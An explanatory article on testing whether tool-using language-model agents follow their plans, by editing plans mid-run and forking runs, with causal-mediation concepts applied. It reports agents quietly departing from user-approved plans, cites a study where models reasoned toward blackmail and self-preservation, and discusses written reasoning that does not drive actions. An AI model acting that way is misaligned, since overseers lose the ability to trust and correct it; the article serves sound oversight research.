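# Perturbing the plans of tool-using language-model agents while they run

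## What is a plan-and-execute agent, and what does it mean to perturb its plan?

A language-model agent combines a large language model, which reads and writes text, with software the model can operate, such as a search engine, a calendar, a code editor, or a company's order database. Many agents work from a plan, a written list of steps or priorities that the agent receives or writes before acting. In a plan-and-execute agent, writing the plan and carrying it out are separate stages. People read these plans to learn what the agent is about to do, and sometimes approve them before it starts.

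One way to test whether the agent's actions depend on the plan is to change the plan while the agent is running and see whether its later actions change too. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2025 and 2026.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a function with particular arguments, such as a price lookup for four named hotels. The surrounding program runs the function and adds the result, called the observation, to the text that the model reads next. An observation may be data, a file listing or an error message. The model then writes another call, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches a limit. The sequence of reasoning, tool calls and observations is called the trajectory.

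Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, write the agent's context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), the observations and actions so far. The agent picks its next action aₜ from a policy π(aₜ | cₜ). They added thoughts to the ordinary actions. A thought is text that the model writes for itself. It doesn't change the outside world or bring back an observation, but it stays in the context and so can affect what the model does later.

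### One task, three designs

AgentDojo is a benchmark built on simulated travel, banking, messaging and office applications. In one small travel task, the user wants the highest-rated of four Paris hotels that costs under 210, for a stay from 1 to 5 May. The agent has to find that hotel's address and add a reminder to the user's calendar to book it.

A ReAct agent decides step by step. It might write a thought saying that it needs ratings and prices, call the ratings tool, read the result, call the price tool, read that result, and continue this way through to the calendar entry. Any plan it has is in its thoughts, not in a separate document, and the model can use those thoughts to break down a goal or change course. If the price lookup fails, the model can account for the failure in its next thought.

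In a plan-and-execute agent with a replanner, the planner first writes the steps: get ratings, get prices, choose, get the address, write the reminder. The executor turns each step into a tool call, and the replanner revises the plan after seeing results. One model may fill all three roles. In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a design for web tasks, the planner is also the replanner. It writes a new plan after every executor step, using the current page and the earlier plans and actions. In one example, the instruction is to follow the top contributor to a GitHub project, and the plan can name that person only after the executor has opened the contributors page. Likewise, in the hotel task, the replanner would put the hotel's name into the step "get the address of the chosen hotel". *Plan-and-Act* argues for replanning on the grounds that an executor with a fixed plan may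 keep following it blindly after, say, a search that returns nothing.

ReWOO, the design of Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *ReWOO*, goes the other way. The planner writes every call before seeing any result and uses placeholders for what it does not yet know. For the hotels, its output could look like this:

```
#E1 = HotelsIn[Paris]
#E2 = Ratings[#E1]
#E3 = Prices[#E1]
#E4 = LLM[best-rated hotel under 210, given #E2 and #E3]
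#E5 = Address[#E4]
#E6 = CreateEvent[25 April, "Booking hotel #E4", #E5]
```

A worker runs the calls and fills in the placeholders, and a solver reads the plan and the collected evidence and writes the answer. This design was meant to save money, since a ReAct agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step. But the plan is rigid. An observation can change what goes into a placeholder, but it cannot add, drop or reorder a call. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an agent in a household game must put a vase in a safe and has about thirty drawers, shelves and cabinets to search. Because the planner cannot look before it plans, it has to list every place the vase might be.

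### Where the plan sits and who can change it

Later work uses other arrangements. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) study SWE-agent, a program that lets a model repair bugs in real code repositories. Its standard plan has four phases: navigate to the relevant files, reproduce the bug with a test, patch the code, and validate the patch. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) supply short plans to agents doing customer-service and office tasks, including the hotel task. In *PLOVER*, Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that operates ordinary screen interfaces by mouse and keyboard while the user watches the plan.

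| Agent | Where the plan sits | Who can change it during a run |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model's own thoughts, in the message history | The model, by adding new thoughts |
| Plan-and-Act | The planner's output, which the executor reads | The planner, after every executor step |
| ReWOO | The planner's output, which the worker runs call by call | Nobody |
| SWE-agent in Liu and colleagues | The system prompt, standing instructions ahead of the task | The experimenter |
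| Agents in Li and colleagues | A developer message, the application's channel for instructions | The experimenter |
| PLOVER | A structured plan on the user's screen | The user and the planner, for steps still to come |

These differences affect what we can learn from editing a plan. In ReWOO, the software runs the listed calls as written, so editing the list directly changes the calls, and there is little to discover. In other agents, a model reads the plan along with the rest of its context and then chooses what to do. Liu and colleagues call the plan in such agents "only advisory" because no mechanism stops the model from skipping a phase. If an agent has a replanner, an edit may last only one step before a new plan replaces it.

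### What counts as a plan perturbation

A plan perturbation, or plan edit, is a deliberate change that the experimenter makes to the plan text while leaving everything else up to that point unchanged. If p is the plan and cₜ is the rest of the context, the next action aₜ comes from π(aₜ | p, cₜ). The edit replaces p with some p′ and keeps cₜ fixed. Ordinary replanning does not count as a perturbation, because a replanner changes the plan in response to new observations. p and cₜ therefore change together, which makes it hard to attribute an action to one or the other.

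An early example of a similar method appears in an appendix to the ReAct paper. In a run of ALFWorld, a text game set in a household, the agent failed after writing a false statement in one of its thoughts. When a person deleted that statement and added some hints to a later thought, the agent finished the task. Yao and colleagues offered this as a way for people to correct agents. It is weak evidence about plans because it covers a single run, the person making the edits knew what had gone wrong, and the hints may have supplied part of the solution. According to *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), ReAct's success on tasks like ALFWorld came from the close similarity between the worked examples in the prompt and the task at hand, rather than from interleaving thoughts with actions or from the specific content of the guidance. The two findings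 can both be true, since a thought might redirect one run even if thoughts in general add little to the average score.

The main edits, with the hotel plan as illustration, are these:

- Removing a step, such as the price lookup. Liu and colleagues removed the reproduction phase in one setting and the validation phase in another.
- Adding a step, such as a check of cancellation terms. In the bug-repair study the additions were runs of the repository's existing tests, and a closing summary of changes.
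- Reordering steps, such as fetching addresses before comparing hotels. The bug-repair version put the patch before the test that reproduces the bug.
- Replacing a step, for instance swapping the hotel price lookup for a restaurant price lookup.
- Changing a priority while keeping all the steps, so that prices come before ratings.
- Deleting the whole plan. What the agent then does on the same task is the no-plan default.

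Liu and colleagues also tried re-inserting the unchanged plan every five steps, which changes how recently the model has seen the plan but not its content. The definition also depends on when the plan is changed. Apart from those reminders, Liu and colleagues made their changes before the run began. Li and colleagues come closer to editing a plan during execution in their AgentDojo tasks, where the agent receives the plan after a saved series of tool calls and results, but the agent has not been working from an earlier version of the plan.

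### An edit to the hotel plan

Suppose the executor has fetched the ratings, and the experimenter then deletes the price step. The edited plan goes straight from fetching ratings to choosing a hotel, finding its address and writing the reminder. The original request still contains the user's limit of 210.

An agent that follows the edited plan next requests the address of the top-rated hotel and never looks up a price. An agent that ignores the edit calls the price tool next, as though the step were still there. An agent that repairs the plan starts by following the edited version, perhaps fetching the address, then checks prices against the limit and changes its choice if the hotel is too expensive. An immediate price lookup is ambiguous, because the same tool call could mean that the edit had no influence or that the model noticed the missing step and restored it at once.

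Changing a priority avoids this problem, because looking up ratings first and looking up prices first are both harmless, and neither needs repair. Li and colleagues made this change to a plan. One version began, "The investigation of ratings for the listed Paris hotels comes first." The other had "prices" instead of "ratings" and was otherwise identical. They ran the model gpt-5.6-luna twice with each version and once with no plan.

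The agent asked for prices first in all five runs, so the ratings-first plan had no visible effect on that call. The two runs with a prices-first plan matched their plan, but they also matched what the agent did with no plan. Someone who saw only those two runs would have recorded perfect plan compliance (agreement between the actions and the plan, whatever the cause) and could easily have concluded that the plan was guiding the agent.

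Unlike in the hotel case, swapping the priority usually redirected the first lookup across the study's 160 tasks. In one airline task, the plan put either the outbound or the return flight first, and the agent searched in the order given in all four runs with a plan. With no plan, it searched for the outbound flight first. If the experimenters had only deleted the outbound-first plan, the first flight search would have stayed the same and the plan would have seemed to have no effect on it, but the swap showed that it did. Deletion also changed how the agent prepared. It looked up the customer's profile before searching in the four runs with a plan, but skipped that lookup in the run without one. The same happened in a case with two customer orders. Deleting a plan removes its advice on preparation as well as its priorities, so deletion cannot substitute for a priority edit.

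### Why it matters whether the plan guides the agent

Reviewing a plan takes less effort than watching every click, which is much of its appeal as a form of oversight. But it saves effort only if the agent then follows the plan the person reviewed. Venkatesan and colleagues describe an imagined compliance analyst who has an agent copy figures from a spreadsheet and a report into a long web form. When an unexpected dialog box appears, the agent adapts without showing what it changed, and it later enters a value in the wrong field. PLOVER instead shows replanning on screen as a proposed change to the remaining steps, and the user can edit those steps without losing finished work.

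In their test of this idea, the agent first attempted 38 difficult tasks alone and fell short on 26. It then retried those 26 with a person intervening about twice per task, and 23 improved, with 17 succeeding completely. This is encouraging for supervised agents, but it is weak evidence that editing a plan steers an agent, because the interventions also included spoken-style guidance and marks drawn on screenshots, and some tasks might have gone better on a second attempt without any help.

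Users complain about agents that depart from an agreed course. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts written in eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out accounts of delegated work going wrong. The model found 4,367 such posts, which contained 6,623 separate failures. In 763 of these failures (11.5%), the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user or shown to them. The researchers call this "execution deviation", and they paraphrase one user's complaint as "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Only two of their 23 failure categories were more common.

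The 11.5% is a share of reported failures, so it doesn't measure how often runs go off plan or how many users have seen it happen. People post about what annoys them, and the Reddit communities lean heavily towards programming. In a hand-checked sample, the classifier raised few false alarms but missed about a third of the relevant labels. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no relation between how failures ranked on Reddit and how many of those users had encountered each one.

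The trend is also hard to interpret. Execution deviation belongs to a wider group of adherence failures, which also includes ignored instructions, and that group fell from 31.43% to 20.65% of reported failures over the 18 months. Agents may have become better at following instructions, but complaints about wasteful, endless or prematurely ended runs took up a growing share over the same period, which pushes the other shares down. Execution deviation also mixes different events. An agent that abandons a plan because a web page has changed and an agent that never used the plan both count, and from the outside, a user would have trouble telling them apart.

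## Why is it hard to tell whether a tool call came from the plan or from an observation?

The agent's first tool call after someone edits its plan is fairly easy to interpret. Only the plan text has changed, so any change in that call beyond the usual variation between runs comes from the text. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) has a similar advantage in one of its tests, where a model receives an intermediate result, such as a list of true and false values, and has to pass it to a tool that makes the final decision. The experimenters alter the result and check whether the tool call contains the altered version or the original.

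By the second call, the edit may have led the agent to use a different tool, read a different result and revise its plan, and each of these changes can affect what it does next.

### Three routes from an edit to a later call

Suppose a run starts with the plan p₁. The agent makes a tool call a₁, and the environment returns the observation o₁. A replanner reads the old plan and the observation and writes a revised plan, p₂. The agent then makes its second call, a₂. If an arrow means "influences", the causal diagram is:

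```
p₁ → a₁ → o₁
p₁ → p₂     o₁ → p₂
p₁ → a₂     o₁ → a₂     p₂ → a₂
```

The record of the first call stays in the context along with its result, so o₁ stands for both here. An edit to p₁ can reach a₂ in three ways:

- Through the text (p₁ → a₂). The original plan is still in the context, and the model reads it when choosing the second call.
- Through a changed observation (p₁ → a₁ → o₁ → a₂). The edit changes the first call, that call brings back something different, and the model reacts to what came back.
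- Through replanning (anything that passes through p₂). The replanner may copy the edited wording into the new plan, or it may write a different plan because it has seen a different observation.

In the hotel task, suppose the edit changes "ratings first" to "prices first" and the agent complies. It now has four prices instead of four ratings. It will probably look up the ratings next because it doesn't have them yet, and it might do so even if someone erased the plan at that point. Alternatively, if two of the hotels cost too much, a replanner might write "get ratings for the two affordable hotels". In either case, the second call in the log would be a ratings lookup.

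Some calls also depend on both sources. The plan supplies the step "get the address of the chosen hotel", and the earlier lookups supply the hotel's name. *AttriGuard* (2026) defines a call's "control effect" as the difference between its log probability given the real observations and its log probability given observations that still supply the facts and parameters needed for the task but don't otherwise steer the agent. An address lookup could have a control effect near zero even though the hotel's name came from an observation, because the agent would have made that call without any other steering.

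### Total effect and fixed-observation effect

Researchers in medicine and the social sciences have long faced the same problem, and their terms apply here. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. Someone deciding whether to use the drug wants its total effect, with patients taking aspirin as they normally would. Someone deciding whether to discourage aspirin during treatment needs the drug's direct effect, with aspirin intake held fixed.

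For a plan edit, the total effect is the whole change in later behaviour, by every route. The fixed-observation effect is the change that remains when the agent sees the same observation under both plans. If A and B are two versions of the plan and c is a particular second call, then:

```
Total effect = P(a₂ = c | do(p₁ = A)) − P(a₂ = c | do(p₁ = B))

Fixed-observation effect at o
  = P(a₂ = c | do(p₁ = A, o₁ = o)) − P(a₂ = c | do(p₁ = B, o₁ = o))
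```

The notation do(p₁ = A) means that the experimenter sets the plan to A and lets everything afterwards change in response. In the second formula, the experimenter also sets the observation. Pearl calls this kind of quantity a controlled direct effect. He also defines a natural direct effect, which holds the middle variable at whatever value it would have had without the change. Measuring this second effect in people would require testing the same patients with and without the treatment, which is rarely feasible. With an agent, an experimenter can save a run and continue it twice from the same point.

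The fixed-observation effect still includes some replanning, because the replanner can copy the edited wording into the new plan, p₂. Isolating the text route requires holding p₂ fixed as well.

An experimenter can also keep the plan and change the observation. *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) does this for models that call tools while answering questions about images. In its causal diagram, tool calls lead to observations, which lead to the answer. The paper replaces the real observation at a single step with a counterfactual one and uses the difference to estimate how much the returned evidence contributed.

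### An invented example

Suppose the user's spending limit is in a file instead of in the request. Plan A starts with "check the budget file" and plan B starts with "check the ratings", and the agent always makes the first lookup in its plan. Observation A is the file, which shows a tight budget, and observation B is a list of ratings. The table gives the chance that the second call is a price lookup, using invented numbers.

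| | Observation A (budget file) | Observation B (ratings) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Plan B | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In ordinary runs, plan A comes with observation A and plan B with observation B, so the total effect is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The other two combinations occur only if an experimenter fixes the observation. The choice of plan makes a difference of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 when the agent has read the budget file and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 when it has read the ratings.

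Both figures are correct. An agent that has just read about a tight budget nearly always checks prices, whatever its plan says, so a plan that mentions a budget has more effect on an agent that has seen only ratings.

Any division of the 0.7 between the plan and the observation is arbitrary. Starting from plan B and observation B, changing only the plan raises the probability of a price lookup by 0.3, and changing only the observation raises it by 0.6. Changing both raises it by 0.7, not 0.9, because either one is often enough to prompt a lookup. Counting the 0.2 overlap toward the observation gives 0.1 for the plan and 0.6 for the observation, while counting it toward the plan gives 0.3 and 0.4. Running more trials won't settle which split to use, since all four probabilities are already known exactly.

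Pearl proves the general rule behind these two splits, which is that the total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, changing plan B to plan A has a direct effect of 0.3. Keeping plan A but changing observation A back to observation B has an effect of −0.4, so the total effect is 0.3 − (−0.4) = 0.7. In linear systems, where the plan makes the same difference under every observation, the direct and indirect effects of the same change add up to the total.

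Averaging the two splits gives a single answer, with 0.2 credited to the plan and 0.5 to the observation, but changing the plan never changes a value in the table by 0.2. Shapley values divide credit by this kind of averaging, and *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) describes earlier work by Shah that applied them to the steps of an agent's run.

A plan and an observation may even interact so strongly that neither has an effect alone. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie about a drug that activates a protein and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, although the treatment works. A plan to "find a voucher code and apply it" could behave the same way. Without a code the agent has nothing to apply, and an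 agent that sees a code but has no such plan may not use it.

Replanning adds a second mediator, which creates more ways to divide the total effect. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* lists eight versions of the indirect effect through one mediator alone, which differ in the values at which each version holds the other influences.

The total effect also depends on the environment and on the agent's first move. Suppose an agent with plan B opens the budget file a quarter of the time anyway. Its chance of looking up prices rises to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, and the total effect falls from 0.7 to 0.55, even though the agent responds to each combination of plan and observation as it did before.

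Fixing the observation can also create a situation that a real agent might seldom reach. In the cell with plan B and observation A, the plan is to check ratings, but the history shows that the agent opened a budget file. This mismatch could affect the agent's behaviour. Mahale measured this problem in a small simulated system in which a later step copies an earlier one 90% of the time. When Mahale changed the earlier step but held the later one at its original value, the result was a continuation that the system would have produced only about 10% of the time.

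### One-off and sustained edits

A one-off edit changes the plan once, and the replanner can then overwrite it. In a sustained edit, the experimenter reapplies the change after every replanning step. If an edit deletes the price lookup and the replanner soon restores it, the one-off edit may have almost no effect on the rest of the run, while the sustained edit could have a large one.

Medical researchers face the same problem when treatments vary over time. *Causal estimation of time-varying treatments in observational studies* gives the example of HIV care before 2016, when patients started treatment only after their count of CD4 immune cells fell below a threshold. Treatment then raised later counts, so the counts and the treatment influenced each other, much as observations and plans do in an agent.

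Naimi, Cole and Kennedy (2017), in *An Introduction to G Methods*, work through a hypothetical study of a million patients. Each patient may receive HIV treatment at the start and again later, with viral load measured in between. The average final CD4 count is 100 cells per cubic millimetre with no treatment, 25 higher with early treatment only, and 50 higher with treatment both times. The early treatment is like a plan edit, the viral load is like the observation, and the later treatment is like the revised plan.

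Their example also shows why an analyst can't just compare old runs that had the same observation. Nothing influences who gets early treatment in this study, so the difference of 27.1 between patients with and without it is its total effect, including its influence on later treatment. Adjusting for viral load in an ordinary regression reduces the figure to 18.0. The adjustment removes the part of the effect that runs through viral load, and it can add bias from unmeasured causes of both viral load and the final count. Similarly, two agent runs might show the same error page because one plan led to a faulty site and the other to a good site that was briefly down. Their later success could then differ for reasons unrelated to the plans. Fixing the observation by experiment avoids this selection.

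Clinical researchers make a similar distinction. *Methods in causal inference. Part 4* defines the intention-to-treat effect as the effect of assigning a treatment, whatever patients go on to do, and the per-protocol effect as the effect if everyone adhered perfectly. The first resembles the effect of a one-off edit, and the second resembles the effect of a sustained edit. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* discusses estimating what the survival difference would have been if patients in the control group hadn't switched treatment. A replanner that restores a deleted step similarly makes it hard to estimate what would have happened if the step had stayed deleted.

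The choice matters for language models as well. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) removed sentences from models' written reasoning in a scenario where the models could blackmail someone. The models often wrote the same idea again later. When the researchers removed a sentence once and let the model continue, the different types of sentence seemed to matter about equally. When they looked only at continuations in which the idea never came back, sentences that set out a plan had noticeably more influence on whether the model chose blackmail, and sentences about self-preservation had almost none. This is similar to a sustained edit, but it selects runs in which the idea stayed away instead of forcing it to stay away.

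| Measurement | What the experimenter controls | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect of a one-off edit | The plan, once | What happens if someone changes the plan and then lets the agent run? |
| Total effect of a sustained edit | The plan, after every replanning step | What happens if the agent has to keep the changed plan? |
| Fixed-observation effect | The plan and the observations | Given what the agent has seen, does the plan affect its next call? |

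For an overseer who approves a plan once and then leaves the agent to run, the total effect of a one-off edit matters most, because the environment and the replanner will also respond in real use. If the software locks the approved plan, the sustained effect matters instead. The fixed-observation effect is more useful to someone who reads the plan during a run to predict or explain the next call, provided that the experimenter fixes observations the agent is likely to meet. A large total effect does not guarantee that the plan will help this reader, since the plan may have determined only the first call, and the observations the rest.

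### Two mistaken inferences

An unchanged action does not prove that the agent ignored the plan. As the flight and hotel examples showed, the agent may make the same call by default, or it may repair the edit.

The effects of different routes can also cancel out. Pearl describes a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself promotes clots, so a harmful direct effect could disappear from the total. Mahale built a simulated chain in which the effects cancel exactly in some runs. A retrieval step produces 0 or 1, a later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the two values. In a run where the tool call reverses the value, a retrieval of 1 gives (1 + 0)/2 and a retrieval of 0 gives (0 + 1)/2. Both equal 0.5, so the retrieval's total effect is zero. With the tool call held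 at its original value, redrawing the retrieval shifts the outcome by 0.25 on average.

The opposite mistake is to conclude from a changed action that the agent read the plan when choosing the second call, when it may have read only the new observation. In the invented example, suppose the bottom-left cell were 0.9 and the top-right cell 0.2. The plan would then make no difference under either observation, yet the total effect would still be 0.7. Changing the plan would still matter a great deal to the user, but only because it changed what the first lookup returned.

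Random variation can produce the same mistake. Mahale's chain also contains a step with no connection to the outcome. In one run the outcome was 1. When Mahale redrew the irrelevant step and every step after it, the average outcome fell to 0.5. Redrawing the retrieval, which does affect the outcome, produced the same fall. This happened because Mahale was comparing a single run with an average of fresh runs, and fresh runs average 0.5 whichever of the two steps changes. When the later steps reused their original random draws, the irrelevant step's effect was zero and the retrieval's was still −0.5. An experimenter who can't control the random draws can still rerun the original plan as many times as the edited one and compare the two sets of runs.

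Edits to text can still be useful evidence despite these two mistakes. In a simple grid world with known states and known best actions, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that edits to an agent's reasoning text could strongly redirect its actions. The study also distinguishes whether information is available to the model from whether that information controls the action, which are easy to confuse.

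### Project Ariadne

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) changes one step in a model's reasoning so that it contradicts the original, then regenerates everything after it. A second model scores how similar the new answer is to the old one, from 0 to 1. If the answers are very similar despite a strong edit, Khanzadeh counts a violation and draws the strong conclusion that the written reasoning did not drive the answer, which the paper calls "causal decoupling".

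The test used an agent based on GPT-4o and reversed the logic of its first reasoning step.

| Type of question | Mean similarity of answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the edited first step denied that humans cause climate change, but the final answer was almost the same as before (similarity 0.9698). Khanzadeh takes results like this as proof that the reasoning is "theater" and that the model answers from what it already knows.

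The method regenerates all the later steps, so it measures the total effect of a one-off edit. A total effect near zero can't show that the model ignored the edited step. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and went back to its usual answer, which it could only do by reading the edit. An agent that corrects a false claim about the climate is using its written reasoning and doing what most users would want.

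The results do support the narrower conclusion that a single false step early on rarely changes this agent's answers to factual questions, but more often changes its answers to mathematical ones. Even this conclusion is tentative, because the paper describes 500 queries but attributes its overall violation rate of 76.7% to 30 reasoning traces. The experiment also involved no tool calls, so the agent had no tool observations to act on. Repeating the edit whenever the agent corrected it would help distinguish an agent that ignores the false step from one that repairs it.

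### How an agent's design adds or removes routes

Some of these difficulties depend on how the agent is built. In ReWOO, the plan is never revised in response to observations, so there is no revised plan p₂, and observations affect later calls only by filling placeholders. This resembles what medical researchers call a static treatment regime, which *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* defines as one not tailored to how the patient changes. An agent with a replanner follows a dynamic regime. Removing the replanner makes an edit's effects easier to trace, but the agent can then no longer adapt its plan to what it observes.

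Another option is to keep the replanner and stop the executor from seeing earlier results. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared four memory settings in a system with a separate planner and executor, using 84 tasks from AgentDojo. The two agents had separate memories of earlier steps, they shared one memory, neither had any, or only the planner did. In the planner-only setting, the executor works from the planner's current instructions alone, so an earlier observation can influence its call only through the plan. This removes the arrow o₁ → a₂.

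Removing the executor's own memory usually did little harm to performance. With GPT-5 as the planner and GPT-5-mini as the executor, the system completed 86.6% of tasks when only the planner had memory, 85.2% when each agent had its own, and 69.5% when neither did. The main exceptions were two pairs with Gemini-2.5-pro as the planner, which did about 10 points worse without the executor's memory. Across all nine pairs of models, giving memory to the planner alone raised success by about 11 to 34 percentage points over no memory.

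These success rates don't measure how much any edit would change a tool call, but they suggest that an experimenter can often remove the executor's direct access to earlier observations without severely reducing the agent's performance. The planner in this system can also inspect the environment itself, so it can get information that didn't come through the executor's tool calls. To hold the planner's observations fixed, an experimenter would have to control those inspections too.

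Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, set a similar condition for faithful reasoning in driving models. Such a model describes the scene, justifies a move, names a manoeuvre and then produces a path for the car. If someone changes the named manoeuvre from keeping the lane to turning right, the car's path has to turn right, and the original scene must have no other way to restore the old path. They point out that consistency between the written reasoning and the action is necessary but not sufficient, because the model could compute the action separately and still write a matching explanation. An executor without memory comes closer to meeting the condition by design, at least for what happened in earlier steps.

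A separate planner and executor also let researchers test the routes one at a time. This is normally hard because o₁ affects a₂ both directly and through the new plan. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) cites a proof by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl that such a variable, called a recanting witness, generally prevents researchers from recovering the effect along just one route. Isolating that effect would require the variable to take its changed value for one route and its original value for the other.

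An experimenter can show the replanner one observation and the executor another, and can do the same with the plan. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) describes a model in which a treatment has two separable parts, one acting only on the middle variable and the other only on the outcome. If the replanner and the executor each receive their own copy of the plan p₁, editing the executor's copy changes the text route, and editing the replanner's copy changes the replanning route. The routes can't be edited separately in an agent where a single model reads one shared history, because there is only one copy of the plan.

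## How can a plan be edited mid-run with everything else held fixed?

An experimenter can save a run partway through, start two continuations from the saved point, and change the plan in only one of them. This is a fork, and each continuation is a branch. Because the branches have the same history, only the edit or chance can make their next tool calls differ. The procedure is:

1. Run the agent to a chosen point, for instance just after the hotel agent has listed the hotels in Paris and before it looks up ratings or prices.
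2. Save the context, meaning everything the model will read, and the state of the environment.
3. Restore the save in two or more branches.
4. Edit the plan in one branch, for instance from "ratings first" to "prices first".
5. Continue every branch with the same model, settings and tools.
6. Record the next tool call and its arguments, the first replanning event, the point where the branches later diverge, and the final result.

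The arguments of the next call matter because two branches can both look up prices, but for different hotels. The first time the agent replans shows whether the edit survived. The edit's total effect is reflected in how the branches later diverge and in the final result.

The experimenter should choose the fork point by a rule fixed in advance. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method for training coding agents, selects up to four points per run, favouring steps where the model is uncertain and steps that change files rather than only read them. This is sensible for training, but results from such points would not describe a typical step. A plan edit may have an unusually large effect where the model is uncertain, and unedited reruns may also disagree more there.

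### Restoring the environment

The context is mostly text and easy to copy, but the environment can differ in ways that nobody sees. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden configuration file that changes while the screenshot stays the same. If only one branch starts with the changed file, the same click could have different results, and the experimenter might attribute the difference to the plan. Bang and colleagues guard against unreliable replays by keeping only runs that succeed on every repetition.

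Existing checkpoint tools save different amounts of state. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints of the agent framework (messages, memory and pending steps), the workspace, and the operating system or virtual machine. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planarian* that rewinding a conversation does not undo a database update, and that restoring files does not restore the programs that were using them. Sandbox tools such as Podman and E2B can restore files and running programs, but not remote services.

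Planarian also covers supported remote services. Before changing a database row, for example, it records the old values so it can restore them. This added 1% to 3% to completion time in system and database administration tasks. It still depends on actions being reversible, so it could not undo a sent email.

Planarian is meant to help agents recover from mistakes. After restoring a saved state, it adds a description of that state and the outcomes of earlier attempts to the agent's context. *AgentRewind* (2026) similarly has the agent write a "rewind memory" about the attempt it is abandoning. Both features help an agent avoid repeating an error, but they would spoil a controlled fork by carrying information from one branch into another. The experimenter has to leave this information out.

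Another way to restore an environment is to repeat the earlier actions in a fresh copy. *The Replay Gap* (2026), which switches the model mid-run instead of editing the plan, did this for 708 branches. The return codes matched the original run for all but one of 11,702 actions. However, a return code mainly shows whether a command succeeded, and two commands with the same code can print different results. Li and colleagues used a stricter check in their AgentDojo tasks, comparing both the observations and the underlying application data. They also found that a change as small as reversing the order of a returned list could affect which record an agent opened first.

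### Finding every copy of the plan

By mid-run, the agent may have repeated its plan in its thoughts, a to-do list, or a progress summary. If the experimenter changes only the original, the edited branch contains two conflicting plans. If the agent then looks up ratings, it may be following a more recent copy of the old plan. A text search will find exact copies but can miss a paraphrase such as "ratings will narrow this down, so I'll start there".

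The experimenter can edit every copy of the plan or delete the copies, but must make any deletion in both branches. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) compared a model's internal activity on histories with and without a plan. Text derived from the plan reappeared in the model's later reasoning, even in the history meant to exclude it. When they removed the reasoning from only that history, the model's activity differed between the two histories even before the plan appeared. Deleting the same text from both branches avoids this difference, although both branches then have an unusual history.

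Some providers return reasoning in encrypted form that outsiders can't inspect or edit. Li and colleagues had 22 such records in their retail dialogues and kept them identical in every condition. These records predated the supplied plan, so they couldn't contain it. In a true mid-run edit, encrypted reasoning could preserve the old plan. Forking the run soon after the agent writes its plan reduces this risk, as does removing the encrypted reasoning from every branch.

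### Stopping before irreversible actions

If the experiment concerns only the agent's next choice, the software can record a tool call without executing it. Li and colleagues let their agents look up records but blocked known writes, such as changes to an order. If writes were executed, a branch could send a real email or book a real room, and in a shared account that booking could change what the other branch finds.

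Li and colleagues included stopped writes in their totals, along with errors, replies that contained no tool call, and runs that reached the limit of ten model responses. Dropping those cases could hide an edit's effect, since a plan might make an agent more likely to ask the user a question and less likely to look anything up.

### Control branches

Editing the instruction under study in a plan can also change the wording, length and consistency of the context. Extra branches help to separate the effects of these changes.

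| Control branch | What the experimenter changes | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited rerun | Nothing | Ordinary variation between runs |
| Paraphrase | The wording, with the same steps and priorities | A response to phrasing alone |
| Sham plan | The useful content, with similar length and format | A response to having any plan-like text |
| No plan | The whole plan, by deleting it | Mistaking the agent's default for plan compliance |
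| Edit to a completed step | A detail that no longer affects the task | A response to any alteration of the plan |

The unedited rerun is essential because agents often get a different result on a second attempt. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 54 successful runs by multi-agent systems and reran each task three times with the same settings. Of the 162 new attempts, 85 failed. If someone had edited the plans before those attempts, even edits with no effect would have looked very harmful.

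Li and colleagues tested a sham plan, a neutral text that kept the plan's general guidance but gave no priority between the two lookups. On airline tasks, this text made gpt-5.4-mini choose one of the lookups first 26.7 percentage points more often than it did with no plan. Comparing a full plan only with no plan would have mixed this effect with the effect of the priority.

A sham plan made by shuffling the hotel plan may still contain useful content, since an agent can work out that it must choose a hotel before finding its address. Changing the completed step "list hotels in Paris" to "list hotels in Lyon" could send the agent back to repeat the search. Changing it to "list the four hotels in Paris" would be a better control, because the agent has already found exactly four.

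### What CausalFlow's reruns can establish

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to failed runs. A language model proposes three small corrections for each step. CausalFlow substitutes a correction, redoes or predicts everything that follows, and attributes the failure to the original step if any of the three corrections leads to success. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across mathematics, programming, web search and medical browsing.

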